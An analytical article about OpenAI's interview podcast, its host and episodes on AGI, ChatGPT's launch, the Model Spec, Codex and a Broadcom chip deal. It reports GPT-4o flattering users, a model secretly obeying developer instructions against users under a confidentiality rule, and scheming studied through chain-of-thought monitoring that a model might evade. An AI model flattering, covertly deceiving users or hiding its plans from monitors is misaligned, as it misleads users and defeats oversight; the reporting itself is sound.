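# The OpenAI Podcast

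## The show, its host and Sam Altman's first episode

The OpenAI Podcast is an interview show from OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its host is Andrew Mayne, a writer who used to work at the company. OpenAI released a one-minute trailer on 13 June 2025 and the first episode, a forty-minute conversation with chief executive Sam Altman, on 18 June. By mid-November 2026 the feed held 22 numbered episodes, on subjects including chip design, web browsers, healthcare and motor racing. OpenAI introduced the series as "honest, long-form conversations" with people inside the company, and in the feed calls it "a practical look at how AI is made and where it's going".

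The guests include several of the people who decide what OpenAI builds and sells, and each conversation is dated, so anyone can compare what they said with what the company did afterwards. It is harder to judge how far to trust the guests, because OpenAI owns the show and is also its subject.

### Format and guests

Every episode runs between 25 and 75 minutes. The shortest is Episode 13, on advertising in ChatGPT, and the longest is Episode 9, on OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. Play Podcasts' *OpenAI Podcast*, a directory entry from June 2026, gives a median of 42 minutes and describes the schedule as monthly, but the dates in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast OpenAI Podcast* are less regular. The first twenty episodes came out on average about every two and a half weeks, but only five days separated Episodes 7 and 8 in October 2025, and almost seven weeks passed between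 Episodes 11 and 12 that winter. OpenAI released ten episodes in the first half of 2026 and then only one more, Episode 22, by mid-November.

Mayne was still the host at Episode 21, according to OpenAI's episode notes. The notes for Episode 22 don't name a host, but neither do those for Episodes 16, 18 and 20, so the omission is weak evidence that the host changed.

The episode notes name 44 different guests, 34 of whom worked for OpenAI. Altman and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, each appeared twice. Seventeen of the 22 episodes had only OpenAI guests. Episode 7, which Mayne recorded live at DevDay, the company's conference for software developers, was the only one without an OpenAI guest.

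The ten outsiders all had some connection to OpenAI or its products. Two college students joined Episode 4 to talk about learning with ChatGPT, including its tutoring setting, Study Mode. The four guests of Episode 7 came from start-ups that build on OpenAI's models: SchoolAI, Jam.dev, the medical-records company Abridge and the code editor Cursor. Two executives of the chipmaker Broadcom appeared in Episode 8 to mark their company's partnership with OpenAI. Vinod Khosla, who appeared in Episode 12, founded a venture firm that invested early in OpenAI. Chase Holden, who appeared in Episode 22, used ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to start a racing-software company. The other guest in that episode was an OpenAI researcher who works with the Chip Ganassi racing team. OpenAI's name appears on the team's number 10 car in the company's account of that collaboration.

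Nobody on the list is a regulator, a journalist or an employee of a rival such as Google or Anthropic. OpenAI invited the outsiders as users, partners and investors, though some may well have had complaints.

### Andrew Mayne

Mayne wrote thrillers and performed magic on television before he worked in AI. One of his series, on the American channel A&E, was called *Don't Trust Andrew Mayne*. At OpenAI he was an early specialist in prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, and then became the company's science communicator, explaining its models to outsiders. He had left the staff by the time the podcast began, and now works as a consultant and venture investor.

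So he had already left OpenAI when he interviewed Altman, but he is now a consultant and investor in the field. That gives him reasons to want AI companies to do well and to stay on good terms with the largest of them. This doesn't make his questions bad, but the episode notes name him without mentioning his business, and a listener who knew only that he was a "former employee" might think he is more of an outsider than he is.

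Mayne's time inside the company helps the interviews. Metacast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), a transcript of Episode 2, records him recalling OpenAI's 2022 Christmas party, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. Altman told the staff there that the excitement had been fun to watch but would die down, a forecast that proved wrong. Few outside interviewers could have brought up that story. The same transcript shows how cozy the conversation is. Asked whether he used ChatGPT to prepare, Mayne joked that a co-producer probably did, though he preferred to think of every question as handmade.

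### Episode 1: children and AGI

The first episode opens with a discussion of parenthood. Altman's son was born in February 2025, and Fortune (2025) quotes him saying he used ChatGPT "constantly" in the first weeks. "I don't know how I would have done that," he said of looking after a baby without it. By June he knew the basics and mostly asked it about developmental stages.

Altman and Mayne then discussed what growing up with AI would be like. Altman described a video of a toddler tapping at a glossy magazine, thinking it was an iPad, and said that children born now would assume the world had always had very smart AI. *‘Kid-pilled’ Sam Altman ‘constantly’ asked ChatGPT questions about his newborn* retells Mayne's reply, a story about a father who was tired of discussing Thomas the Tank Engine and put ChatGPT into voice mode for his child. An hour later, the child was still talking to it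 about trains.

In this part of the conversation, Altman said, "My kids will never be smarter than AI." He was answering a friendly question about parenting, which TechRadar's *‘My kids will never be smarter than AI’* called a softball. The June remark was not an unguarded one, because he had made the same prediction five months earlier. *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter* (Dyos, 2025) reported that he said this on a different podcast, referring to the child he was then expecting. He added on that occasion that human ability would keep its value, though the valuable part would no longer be "raw, intellectual horsepower". His son was four months old at the time of the June remark, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction is true.

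Altman acknowledged that there would be problems along the way. According to BriefRead's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what’s next*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he mentioned parasocial relationships, the one-sided attachments people form with celebrities and now with chatbots. He remained optimistic about the overall effect on children.

Altman then discussed artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but OpenAI's own speakers define it in different ways on the show, and Altman said in the first episode that the meaning keeps changing. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"* quotes him as saying that the definition people would have offered five years earlier was "now, like, well surpassed". It also reports his prediction that more people would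 believe each year that AGI had arrived. He did not believe so yet, even with o3, which was then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model.

This is a fair account of the past. Someone in 2020 who imagined a program that could pass professional exams, write working code and hold a conversation on any subject might well have called it AGI. The forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong, since it predicts only that more people will come to hold an opinion. The definition has also mattered to OpenAI's business. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer at the time, had reportedly written a profit-based definition of AGI into their contracts. Such a contract would give Altman some reason to keep his public definition loose.

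### A test for superintelligence

Altman was more definite about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He would call a system superintelligent if it could make new scientific discoveries on its own or greatly increase what human researchers achieve. He said in June 2025 that no system had done so, though he found the pace of progress "super impressive". He linked this test to his hope that the technology would speed up science and so lead to better treatments for disease.

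A system could pass that test either by making discoveries on its own, which is hard, or by helping scientists work much faster. The second is easier, and a very good search engine might do it in some fields.

Altman later spoke to the economist Tyler Cowen in the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He said GPT-5 was the first model to show "a glimmer of AI doing new science". He meant "very tiny things", such as an idea or some useful help with a paper. He thought there was a chance that GPT-5's successor, GPT-6, could "really do it".

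In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. By October Altman was telling the Stripe co-founder John Collison on Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, about internal experiments on problems as hard as Navier–Stokes, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The test for superintelligence, as Altman worded it in June 2025, has therefore been met in at least one field, but it was probably too easy to establish superintelligence. He asked for a discovery, and a system can make one in mathematics, where a proof is enough to establish a result, without being far beyond people at everything else. The treatments for disease that he had in mind also need laboratories, patients and years of trials.

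### Products and the name "GPT-5"

After science, the two men discussed products, and Mayne did much of the praising himself. According to BriefRead, he explained how much better Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, had become since OpenAI moved it to o3. He also admired how Deep Research, a feature that searches the web and writes reports, followed up leads without being told to. Altman told a story about someone who used Deep Research to learn one subject after another. OpenAI folded Operator into a new ChatGPT agent the following month.

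When Mayne asked for a GPT-5 release date, Altman said, "Probably sometime this summer," and added that he did not know exactly when. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025. The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), a transcript of another interview, records him showing the model to the journalist Cleo Abram a day later. This was the plainest prediction in the episode and it came true, but it was a safe one because the launch was only seven weeks away and Altman, as chief executive, controlled it.

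Mayne then asked whether he would be able to tell GPT-5 from a very good GPT-4.5. "Not necessarily," said Altman. OpenAI could keep improving 4.5, "or at some point you could call it five". The company used to train one large model, release it and start on the next. Now it can keep training a finished model after release (the field calls this post-training), so a product can improve without any obvious point at which to give it a new number. Altman described an internal debate over whether to raise the number or to keep updating a model under the same name, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o.

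Altman was being frank about the most anticipated AI release of the year. Investors and journalists were treating "GPT-5" as a measure of whether progress was continuing, and he said the name was partly a matter of choice. An outside interviewer might have pressed him on what anyone should then conclude from the number. Still, Mayne did ask about the name, and that question drew out more than the one about dates.

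Altman had also wondered aloud whether later updates should keep the name "GPT-5" or become 5.1, 5.2 and so on. OpenAI chose the numbered names. The podcast's eleventh episode, released by 2 December 2025, was about the behavior of GPT-5.1.

### The New York Times, privacy and trust

The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The newspaper asked for OpenAI to preserve users' conversations, including those it would normally have deleted after 30 days, as possible evidence of ChatGPT reproducing Times articles. A magistrate judge granted a preservation order in May 2025, a month before the episode.

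According to BriefRead, Altman called the request a "crazy overreach". He argued that people have private conversations with ChatGPT and that society needs a framework to protect them. He hoped the dispute would get people talking about privacy and AI.

The courts gave Altman part of what he wanted. A district judge rejected OpenAI's objection to the order within days of the episode, but the general duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million old conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. Altman's privacy argument has force, because few users can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read their chats. It also served OpenAI's interest as a defendant that would rather not search or surrender its records.

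A few minutes later, in answer to a question about advertising, Altman said that people trust ChatGPT a great deal. He found this odd because the system hallucinates, meaning it presents false statements as fact. He said people should trust it less than they do.

On its own, the remark sounds like a safety warning, and a useful one, coming from the person who sells the product. But Altman made it while explaining why OpenAI, which he said had no current plans for ads, would have to be careful with them. His reason was that users would stop trusting the answers if they suspected that someone had paid for them. In a single answer, he treated users' trust both as a mistake and as something the company wants to keep. Both can be true, but to reconcile them OpenAI would have to make the system reliable enough to deserve the trust, and he did not say in the remark how far off that was.

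The conversation then moved from advertising to social media. Altman criticized feeds that hold people's attention against their long-term interests, and he admitted a similar failure at OpenAI, whose models had become too agreeable.

### Stargate, physics and devices

Stargate is a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. OpenAI announced it in January 2025, with partners including the investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle. Altman described it to Mayne as an effort to finance and build an unprecedented amount of compute (the chips, buildings and power that AI models run on). According to BriefRead's summary, he argued that current AI does far less than it could with more compute. He talked about how many companies and countries such construction involves. He also said he was disappointed in Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later fell out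 with it, for trying to derail the project.

The spending followed, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* in October 2025, the interviewer worried aloud about fitting the list of OpenAI's recent deals into their 30 minutes. Deals are promises to build, and they do not show that the compute will earn back its cost. OpenAI could also hardly have denied that more compute would make AI more useful while it was raising money to buy some. A year later, more than twenty minutes of Altman's conversation on Cheeky Pint were about compute and the revenue each gigawatt of it could bring in.

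Altman joked about building a giant particle accelerator, then speculated about whether AI might solve high-energy physics from data physicists already have. He also talked about the energy AI would need and the possibility of getting it from advanced nuclear power.

The last large topic was hardware. OpenAI had recently agreed to buy the device company of Jony Ive, the designer of the iPhone. Altman said the two of them wanted to build machines that would know more about their surroundings and their owner's life, and that people could use without typing or looking at a screen. He argued that existing computers were designed for a world without AI. He was describing an aim, and the summary includes no launch date, so it is hard to hold him to any of this. As of mid-November 2026, none of the podcast's 22 episodes was about a device.

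Toward the end, Altman advised a 25-year-old to learn to use AI tools and to work on resilience, adaptability and creativity. He also predicted that OpenAI would employ more people after AGI than before it, and that each of them would be vastly more productive. Checking that prediction would require deciding when AGI had arrived, and Altman had said half an hour earlier that the definition changes every year.

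## What researchers said about ChatGPT, AGI and safety

### The launch of ChatGPT

The guests on the second episode, released on 1 July 2025, are Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. They start with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The team had planned to call the product "Chat with GPT-3.5", and Turley said they shortened the name roughly a day before release. The underlying model was already months old, so the staff expected little from what Mayne remembered as a "low key research preview".

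Some people at OpenAI doubted that ChatGPT was good enough to release. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist, asked it ten hard questions. In CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, Chen recalls that Sutskever got answers he thought acceptable on "maybe only on five of them", and says the company was still deciding the night before the launch whether to release it. Turley spent the first day after the launch wondering whether the usage dashboard was broken, and on the third he still expected interest to fade. By the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. It kept crashing because OpenAI had run out of processors and database connections.

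Chen and Turley used this story to argue for iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing models early and correcting them based on how people use them. Chen said people who train a model get used to its abilities so quickly that they can't imagine seeing it for the first time. He argued that debate inside the company can't make up for that, so OpenAI should release the model and watch what happens. "And if you need to revert something, that's fine," he added. Turley said OpenAI used to ship models like hardware, in rare launches that had to be right, and now ships them like software, with frequent updates that it can reverse. He was glad the team hadn't waited two more weeks to train a better model, because it would have lost two weeks of feedback. For example, ChatGPT launched without a chat history, which was the first thing users asked for.

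This is convincing as an argument about usefulness. Nobody at OpenAI predicted the demand, and it's hard to think of an internal test that would have revealed it. But the launch is one case, and the guests chose it because it went well. It showed that the public would put up with answers that Sutskever would not, but not that those answers were good enough.

OpenAI can revert to an older model, but it can't take back advice that users have already followed or instructions they have already copied. Chen said feedback had also become part of safety. He is surely right about harms that users notice and report, but feedback works less well for harms that users enjoy.

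### Sycophancy and time spent

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, caused such a harm in April 2025 by making the model flatter users. Mayne joked that it was telling people they had an IQ of 190. When he asked what had gone wrong, Chen explained the problem in terms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's reactions to its answers.

Users can click a thumbs-up button when they enjoy a conversation. OpenAI uses these reactions, along with other signals, to build reward models, which are separate models that score possible answers. It then trains the chatbot to prefer answers that score well. But a thumbs-up doesn't record why the user clicked it. Some people approve of an answer because it is correct, and others because it flatters them. If the second group is large enough and OpenAI gives their clicks too much weight, the chatbot learns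 to praise people, which Chen said "may be obvious in retrospect".

Chen was pleased with the response. He said that only "a small fraction of our power users" had flagged the problem, and that OpenAI had picked it up fairly early and treated it seriously. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's own review of 2 May 2025, is more critical. It supports his account of the speed, since OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, and the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, a decision it later called wrong. It also said that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably weakened the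 signal that limited flattery.

Chen left out that OpenAI had a warning before the launch and set it aside because users liked the model. The small number of complaints isn't very reassuring, because people who enjoy flattery have little reason to report it.

Mayne then brought up social media, where companies earn more the longer people stay. Turley replied, "time spent, it's very much not the thing we optimize for". He argued that people use ChatGPT to get things done, and that a better model finishes the job in fewer turns. He did care whether users were still coming back after three months, because he took that as a sign that the product was valuable.

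In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that the flattering version of GPT-4o had done well in OpenAI's trials partly because users were more likely to return to it, and that Turley had told staff in October of a goal to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Neither finding shows that OpenAI was maximizing time spent rather than retention, so Turley's statement may be literally true. But people also return every day to things that are bad for them, and a company that rewards return visits can produce the dependence Mayne was asking about.

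The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. Seven more lawsuits followed in November. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, and a complaint is not evidence of what the company optimized for. Turley had raised the risk himself, telling Mayne that more young people were using ChatGPT as a "thought partner", that this could be harmful in some cases, and that OpenAI had to detect those cases. His defense also relied on OpenAI having the right incentives, an argument that became weaker in early 2026, when the company began testing advertisements.

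### AGI as automated research

Episode 5, released on 15 August 2025, featured Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Szymon Sidor, a researcher who had attended the same high school in Poland. Mayne asked how they would explain AGI to a younger sibling. Pachocki said that a few years earlier, holding a conversation, solving math problems and doing research had seemed like one distant ability. He said they had since turned out to be separate, and that AI could already do the first two.

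His test for AGI was now whether AI could automate the discovery of new technology. According to the transcript of *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), he thought "a big computer that is coming up with ideas" that change how people understand the world was possible and "not that far away". Altman had proposed nearly the same test eight weeks earlier, but for superintelligence. Listeners therefore need to know what OpenAI's leaders would count as AGI or superintelligence when they say that either is close.

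Pachocki wanted a new measure because the old ones were becoming less useful. One reason is saturation. Once a model performs among the best contestants in the hardest high-school competitions, those competitions can't measure further improvement. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that laboratories were still reporting scores on grade-school arithmetic problems in 2024, then went through three harder tests in quick succession before OpenAI's model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

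The other reason is that laboratories have learned to train for particular skills. When OpenAI improved its early GPT models mainly by making them larger, a higher math score usually meant a better model overall. Now a model can be far better at math than at writing, so its math score is a weaker guide to its other abilities. Sidor suggested looking at how people use ChatGPT, since they bring it every kind of task. Pachocki thought this measure was incomplete too, because OpenAI might soon use much more compute on one important problem than any customer would pay for, and usage figures would not reflect the result.

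Sidor also responded to headlines that put AI's economic impact at only about 3%, saying he saw no reason why it shouldn't be 10% in a year and 20% in two. He didn't define the percentage, so nobody can check whether he was right about the first year.

Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, got much less attention in the episode. Pachocki said OpenAI's researchers naturally thought about automating their own work, which could include research on alignment and safety. He didn't explain how people would check alignment research done by a system whose own alignment was in doubt. One encouraging observation was that the Olympiad model correctly recognized when it had made no progress on a problem, since a model that reports failure is less likely to hallucinate a proof.

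Pachocki didn't say what year he meant by "not that far away". The guests of Episodes 15 and 20 gave no date for AGI either, and MyPodcastData's copies of the notes to the first twenty episodes don't include one, although the Episode 6 notes mention a "2030 outlook". Altman was more specific on a livestream in October 2025, when he announced internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that OpenAI might miss them. In an April 2026 interview on another podcast, which The Transcript Desk transcribes in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, the host asked Pachocki about both dates.

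The first date has now passed. "Intern" is a vague term, and by June 2026 guests on the show said they were already giving a coding agent a task and going to lunch while it worked. Carrying out assigned tasks unsupervised is much of what a research intern does. The 2028 goal is harder because a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking.

### From borrowed proofs to new ones

In Episode 17, released on 28 April 2026, the OpenAI researchers Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu explained why mathematics gave OpenAI the best opportunity to show that its models could discover things. A proof may take days or years of consistent reasoning, and one mistake ruins it, so a system that can produce a proof must be able to find its own errors. Other people can then check the result. Bubeck measured progress in "AGI time", the length of human thinking that a model can imitate. According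 to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he said this had grown from minutes two years earlier to days, or even a week, by the time of the episode.

Ryu said he had spent more than 40 hours without progress on a 42-year-old question about Nesterov's method, a standard technique for finding the minimum of a function. He then solved it with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings. He did much of the work himself, catching the model's errors and steering it toward the more promising ideas, so this is evidence that the model helped an expert. Ryu and Bubeck both stressed that expertise was important, and said that amateurs who post long AI-written proofs online are usually wrong.

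Bubeck also had to explain an embarrassing announcement he made in 2025, that OpenAI's models had found solutions to ten of the many open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had mostly found existing solutions in the literature, but many readers thought he meant new proofs, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the claim. Bubeck told Mayne that the models had since produced more than ten solutions that were new and worth publishing.

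Five weeks later, in Episode 20, Alexander Wei, Hongxun Wu and Lijie Chen discussed a much stronger case, a model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with the right spacing gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The term *c*/log log *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the count rises only a little faster than *n* itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the count would eventually stay below *n*^(1 + ε). The model found arrangements that break this limit for some fixed ε, using class field theory, a part of number theory that mathematicians had hardly ever applied to such questions.

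*How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, an episode of the OpenAI Podcast, explains how the team came to believe the proof. They had been testing new internal models on a selection of Erdős problems, and two different models returned what looked like correct solutions. They asked the model to check its work, then took the proof to mathematicians at OpenAI. One of them said at first that it was definitely wrong, and later put the odds at 50%. Wei had been waiting for someone to find the bug, but after about a day of failing to find a mistake, the mathematicians accepted the proof.

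The model could run code and search the web, and one of its first steps was to look up "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary. Its reasoning was 125 pages long. With enough thinking time, it solved the problem in about half of its attempts.

The best evidence came from mathematicians outside the company, whom OpenAI had asked to review the proof. They improved on its bound and, within about a week, used the idea to disprove another conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The guests did not say how many of the selected problems the models had failed to solve, so listeners cannot judge how often the models succeed. They did say that models were good at combining distant ideas but could not yet build a new mathematical theory, and that this might take much longer.

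Mayne asked what they hoped to see next. Wu named P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Wei's next milestone was AI that can do AI research, the goal Pachocki had described in Episode 5. Chen wanted a model to produce completely new ideas. He said nobody had really seen this yet, although he found some of the abandoned attempts in the 125 pages creative.

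The disproof justified the guests' optimism about mathematics, but there is less evidence for Pachocki's larger claim about technology that changes the world.

### The Model Spec

Deciding how models should behave becomes more important as they become more capable. OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document of about 100 pages called the Model Spec, which Jason Wolfe, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, discussed in Episode 15 on 25 March 2026. Turley had already defended the idea in Episode 2. If a model does something objectionable, he said, anyone can look up whether it broke the rules, and if it followed them, "you know who to criticize".

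The core of the spec is a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer building on the model, then the user's. Wolfe explained that OpenAI doesn't want all of its own rules at the top, so it gives each one a level of authority. A few safety rules override both developers and users. Most of the others, such as those on tone, are defaults that users can change by asking.

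Wolfe's most informative example was a mistake in OpenAI's Model Spec. Earlier versions had models keep developers' instructions confidential by default, since a company may not want its customer-service bot to reveal them. In controlled tests, OpenAI found that a model might secretly follow a developer's instruction against the user's wishes and justify this by the confidentiality rule. In the transcript of the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), Wolfe says that his team thought it had already tested for such interactions. OpenAI rewrote the spec to put honesty above confidentiality. The spec also once allowed white lies but now forbids them. The confidentiality mistake is good evidence that writing rules for models is difficult, and Wolfe had no obvious reason to volunteer it.

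He said OpenAI tests its models across the whole spec and that they are following it more closely over time, but he gave no figures. He also described the spec as a "north star" that is often ahead of the models' behavior. That is a sensible way to use such a document, but it makes the spec a weak guarantee of how the models will behave, as OpenAI's disclosures of misbehaving agents later in 2026 showed.

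Wolfe compared OpenAI's three goals in releasing models to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, with "maintain OpenAI's license to operate" corresponding to the robot's duty to protect itself. The full wording in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds "protecting it from legal and reputational harm", so the company's own interests are among the reasons for the rules. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that these goals are its own, and that it wants models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue even the benefit of humanity on their own initiative.

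So it matters who is at the top of the chain. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, praises much of the document but includes the objection that a decent spec for public models is little comfort if the company's internal models follow a different one. Mayne didn't ask about internal models. The commentary also complains that the examples often assume convenient circumstances, whereas Wolfe told Mayne that they were meant to settle borderline cases.

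Wolfe also studies scheming, in which a model strategically deceives people. For this work he relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing models for what they write there, because a model punished for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. Wolfe said the policy had worked and that models "are very honest in their chain of thought". He had seen behavior that looked like an innocent mistake until he read the chain of thought and found that it was deliberate. Such cases show that the method catches some deception, but they can't show how much it misses, because a model that successfully hid its plan would look innocent in both its behavior and its chain of thought.

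### Biological risk and evaluations

In Episode 16, released on 16 April 2026, Joy Jiao and Yunyun Wang presented OpenAI's models for the life sciences. According to the episode notes, about six of its 44 minutes cover biological risk, access and safeguards. The same answer can help one person design a vaccine and another make a weapon. According to *AI for Life Sciences* (zhbchao, 2026), an apparently machine-made summary, the proposed solution is to give different users different levels of access, use traceable materials and have human scientists review the work.

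OpenAI takes a similar position in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, its plan to give trusted defenders advanced tools while it develops safeguards. It is reasonable to depart here from the approach Chen and Turley defended, because OpenAI can't withdraw a recipe for a pathogen the way it can withdraw a flattering chatbot after three days. Restricted access can still fail if OpenAI misidentifies its users or someone steals the model.

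Testing the safeguards is also difficult. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, most people who are skilled at breaking through a model's defenses can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists don't know how to break through those defenses. OpenAI pairs them up for its most sophisticated tests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, saw the company's precautions with ChatGPT Agent as a sign that there was still time to safeguard powerful models if people acted decisively.

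Episode 21, with Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI, was about evaluations, the tests that companies use to find out what a model can do. In February 2026, on another podcast, Latent Space, OpenAI's evaluations team had explained in detail how one of these, SWE-bench Verified, fails. It measures how well a model can fix bugs in real software. Some models had been trained on the problems, and some of the tests used to grade the fixes were so narrow that they rejected correct ones. The team was moving to a newer benchmark.

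The same interview connected this work to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. A faulty test can do more damage when used for these decisions than when used in a product announcement. If it underestimates what a model knows about biology, OpenAI may release the model with too few safeguards, and user feedback would come too late to help.

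## Coding agents, custom chips, jobs and advertising

OpenAI also uses test scores to sell its models, but they gave little reason to choose GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. It solved 74.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 had already solved 74.9% of a slightly smaller set. OpenAI released both the new model and Episode 6 of the podcast on 15 September 2025. The guests, Greg Brockman and the Codex engineering lead Thibault Sottiaux, offered the model's ability to keep working for hours as another reason to use it.

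### Codex and its harness

OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic in AI coding. According to Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, Anthropic had dominated the field for more than a year, and its coding agent, Claude Code, brought in about a tenth of the company's $5 billion in revenue. Brockman said on the podcast that OpenAI had begun 2025 with the goal of "an agentic software engineer by the end of the year".

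A language model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to act on a computer. If a user asks the model to fix a bug, the harness gives it the request and the relevant files. The model writes a command to run a test, the harness runs it and returns the error message, and the model edits the code and tries again. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes this loop between user, model and tools as the core of the system. The harness also stores the conversation.

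OpenAI develops the model and the harness together. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness", so they learn to use tools and recover from failures during training. The claim about working for hours therefore applies to the model and harness together, and the same model might do worse in another company's software.

Sottiaux said OpenAI had seen GPT-5-Codex work "up to seven hours for very complex refactorings", which reorganize code without changing what it does. He added, "We haven't seen other models do that before." Seven hours was the company's own best case, and the published quotation doesn't include how often such long runs succeeded. Running time is also a poor guide to how much a model achieved, since a slow model could take seven hours over something a programmer would finish in one.

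METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a better measure. It estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In August 2025, METR estimated that length at a little over two hours for GPT-5. In November 2026, it reported that the best public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

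So Sottiaux's seven hours probably overstated the model's ability, but he was right about the direction. A month later, in Episode 8, Altman made a bolder forecast, saying that Codex could already do a few hours of work and that the next version might do a few days' worth at the level of one of the best engineers, "or maybe that takes a few more versions". Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so models reached that length in about 13 months, though a 50% success rate is well below what an employer would expect of a top engineer.

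It is harder to tell whether OpenAI met its goal for the end of 2025, because Brockman said that "figuring out exactly what that means" had been part of the work. By then the Codex team had run into a new problem, because people couldn't review code as fast as the agents wrote it. OpenAI built a Codex reviewer, and staff were upset when it broke because they felt they had lost a safety net. In January 2026, Software Engineering Daily (2026) introduced an interview with Sottiaux by describing planning, review and deployment as the new bottlenecks across the industry. In May, OpenAI presented Codex at one of its own events as an agent for office work in general.

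The OpenAI Podcast notes for Episode 6 list multi-agent systems, a 2030 outlook and compute scarcity among the topics. In Episode 8, Brockman said that ideally everyone would have an agent working for them day and night, running on their own chip. Ten billion people would need ten billion chips, and he said the world was nowhere near being able to build that many. OpenAI announced a chip deal in the same episode.

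### The Broadcom deal

OpenAI released Episode 8 on 13 October 2025 as part of its announcement of the work with Broadcom. Altman and Brockman appeared with Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, and Charlie Kawwas, who runs its semiconductor business. According to the episode's transcript, *OpenAI x Broadcom* (2025), the companies had spent 18 months designing a chip and had more recently begun work on the whole system around it. They planned to start installing the systems at the end of 2026 and to deploy 10 gigawatts over the following three years.

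Gigawatts measure the power the equipment draws, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Altman expected OpenAI to finish 2025 with slightly more than 2 gigawatts in total and said its recent partnerships would bring that close to 30. The 2025 forecast was accurate, as Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, confirmed the 2-gigawatt figure in Episode 12. Brockman still called 10 gigawatts "a drop in the bucket", though Altman said it was "a big drop".

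OpenAI wanted its own chip because it knows exactly what the chip will have to do. Most AI runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, which are flexible enough for many kinds of work. Altman praised that flexibility for research, but ChatGPT's daily work is the narrower task of inference, or running a finished model to answer requests. Tan explained that training chips need more computing power and stronger networking, while inference chips need more memory, and faster access to it, relative to their computing power. A company that designs the chip, the racks and the model together can leave out what it doesn't need. Altman wanted "the most intelligence we can get out of each unit of energy" because he expected energy to become the limit.

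Another reason for making custom chips was control. Brockman said OpenAI had advised chip start-ups from about 2017 on where AI was heading, and that many of them didn't listen. Tan said, "If you do your own chips, you control your destiny." OpenAI would still depend on Broadcom, which Altman acknowledged was doing the same work for OpenAI's competitors.

Brockman also said that OpenAI's own models had helped design the chip and had greatly reduced the area some components needed. Human experts could have found the same improvements, he said, but some were so far down their lists that reaching them would have taken another month. Kawwas later said that AI was saving Broadcom the work of dozens of software engineers, but that on the hardware side "we're not there yet". The two men may have been describing different teams, but Mayne didn't ask whether they were.

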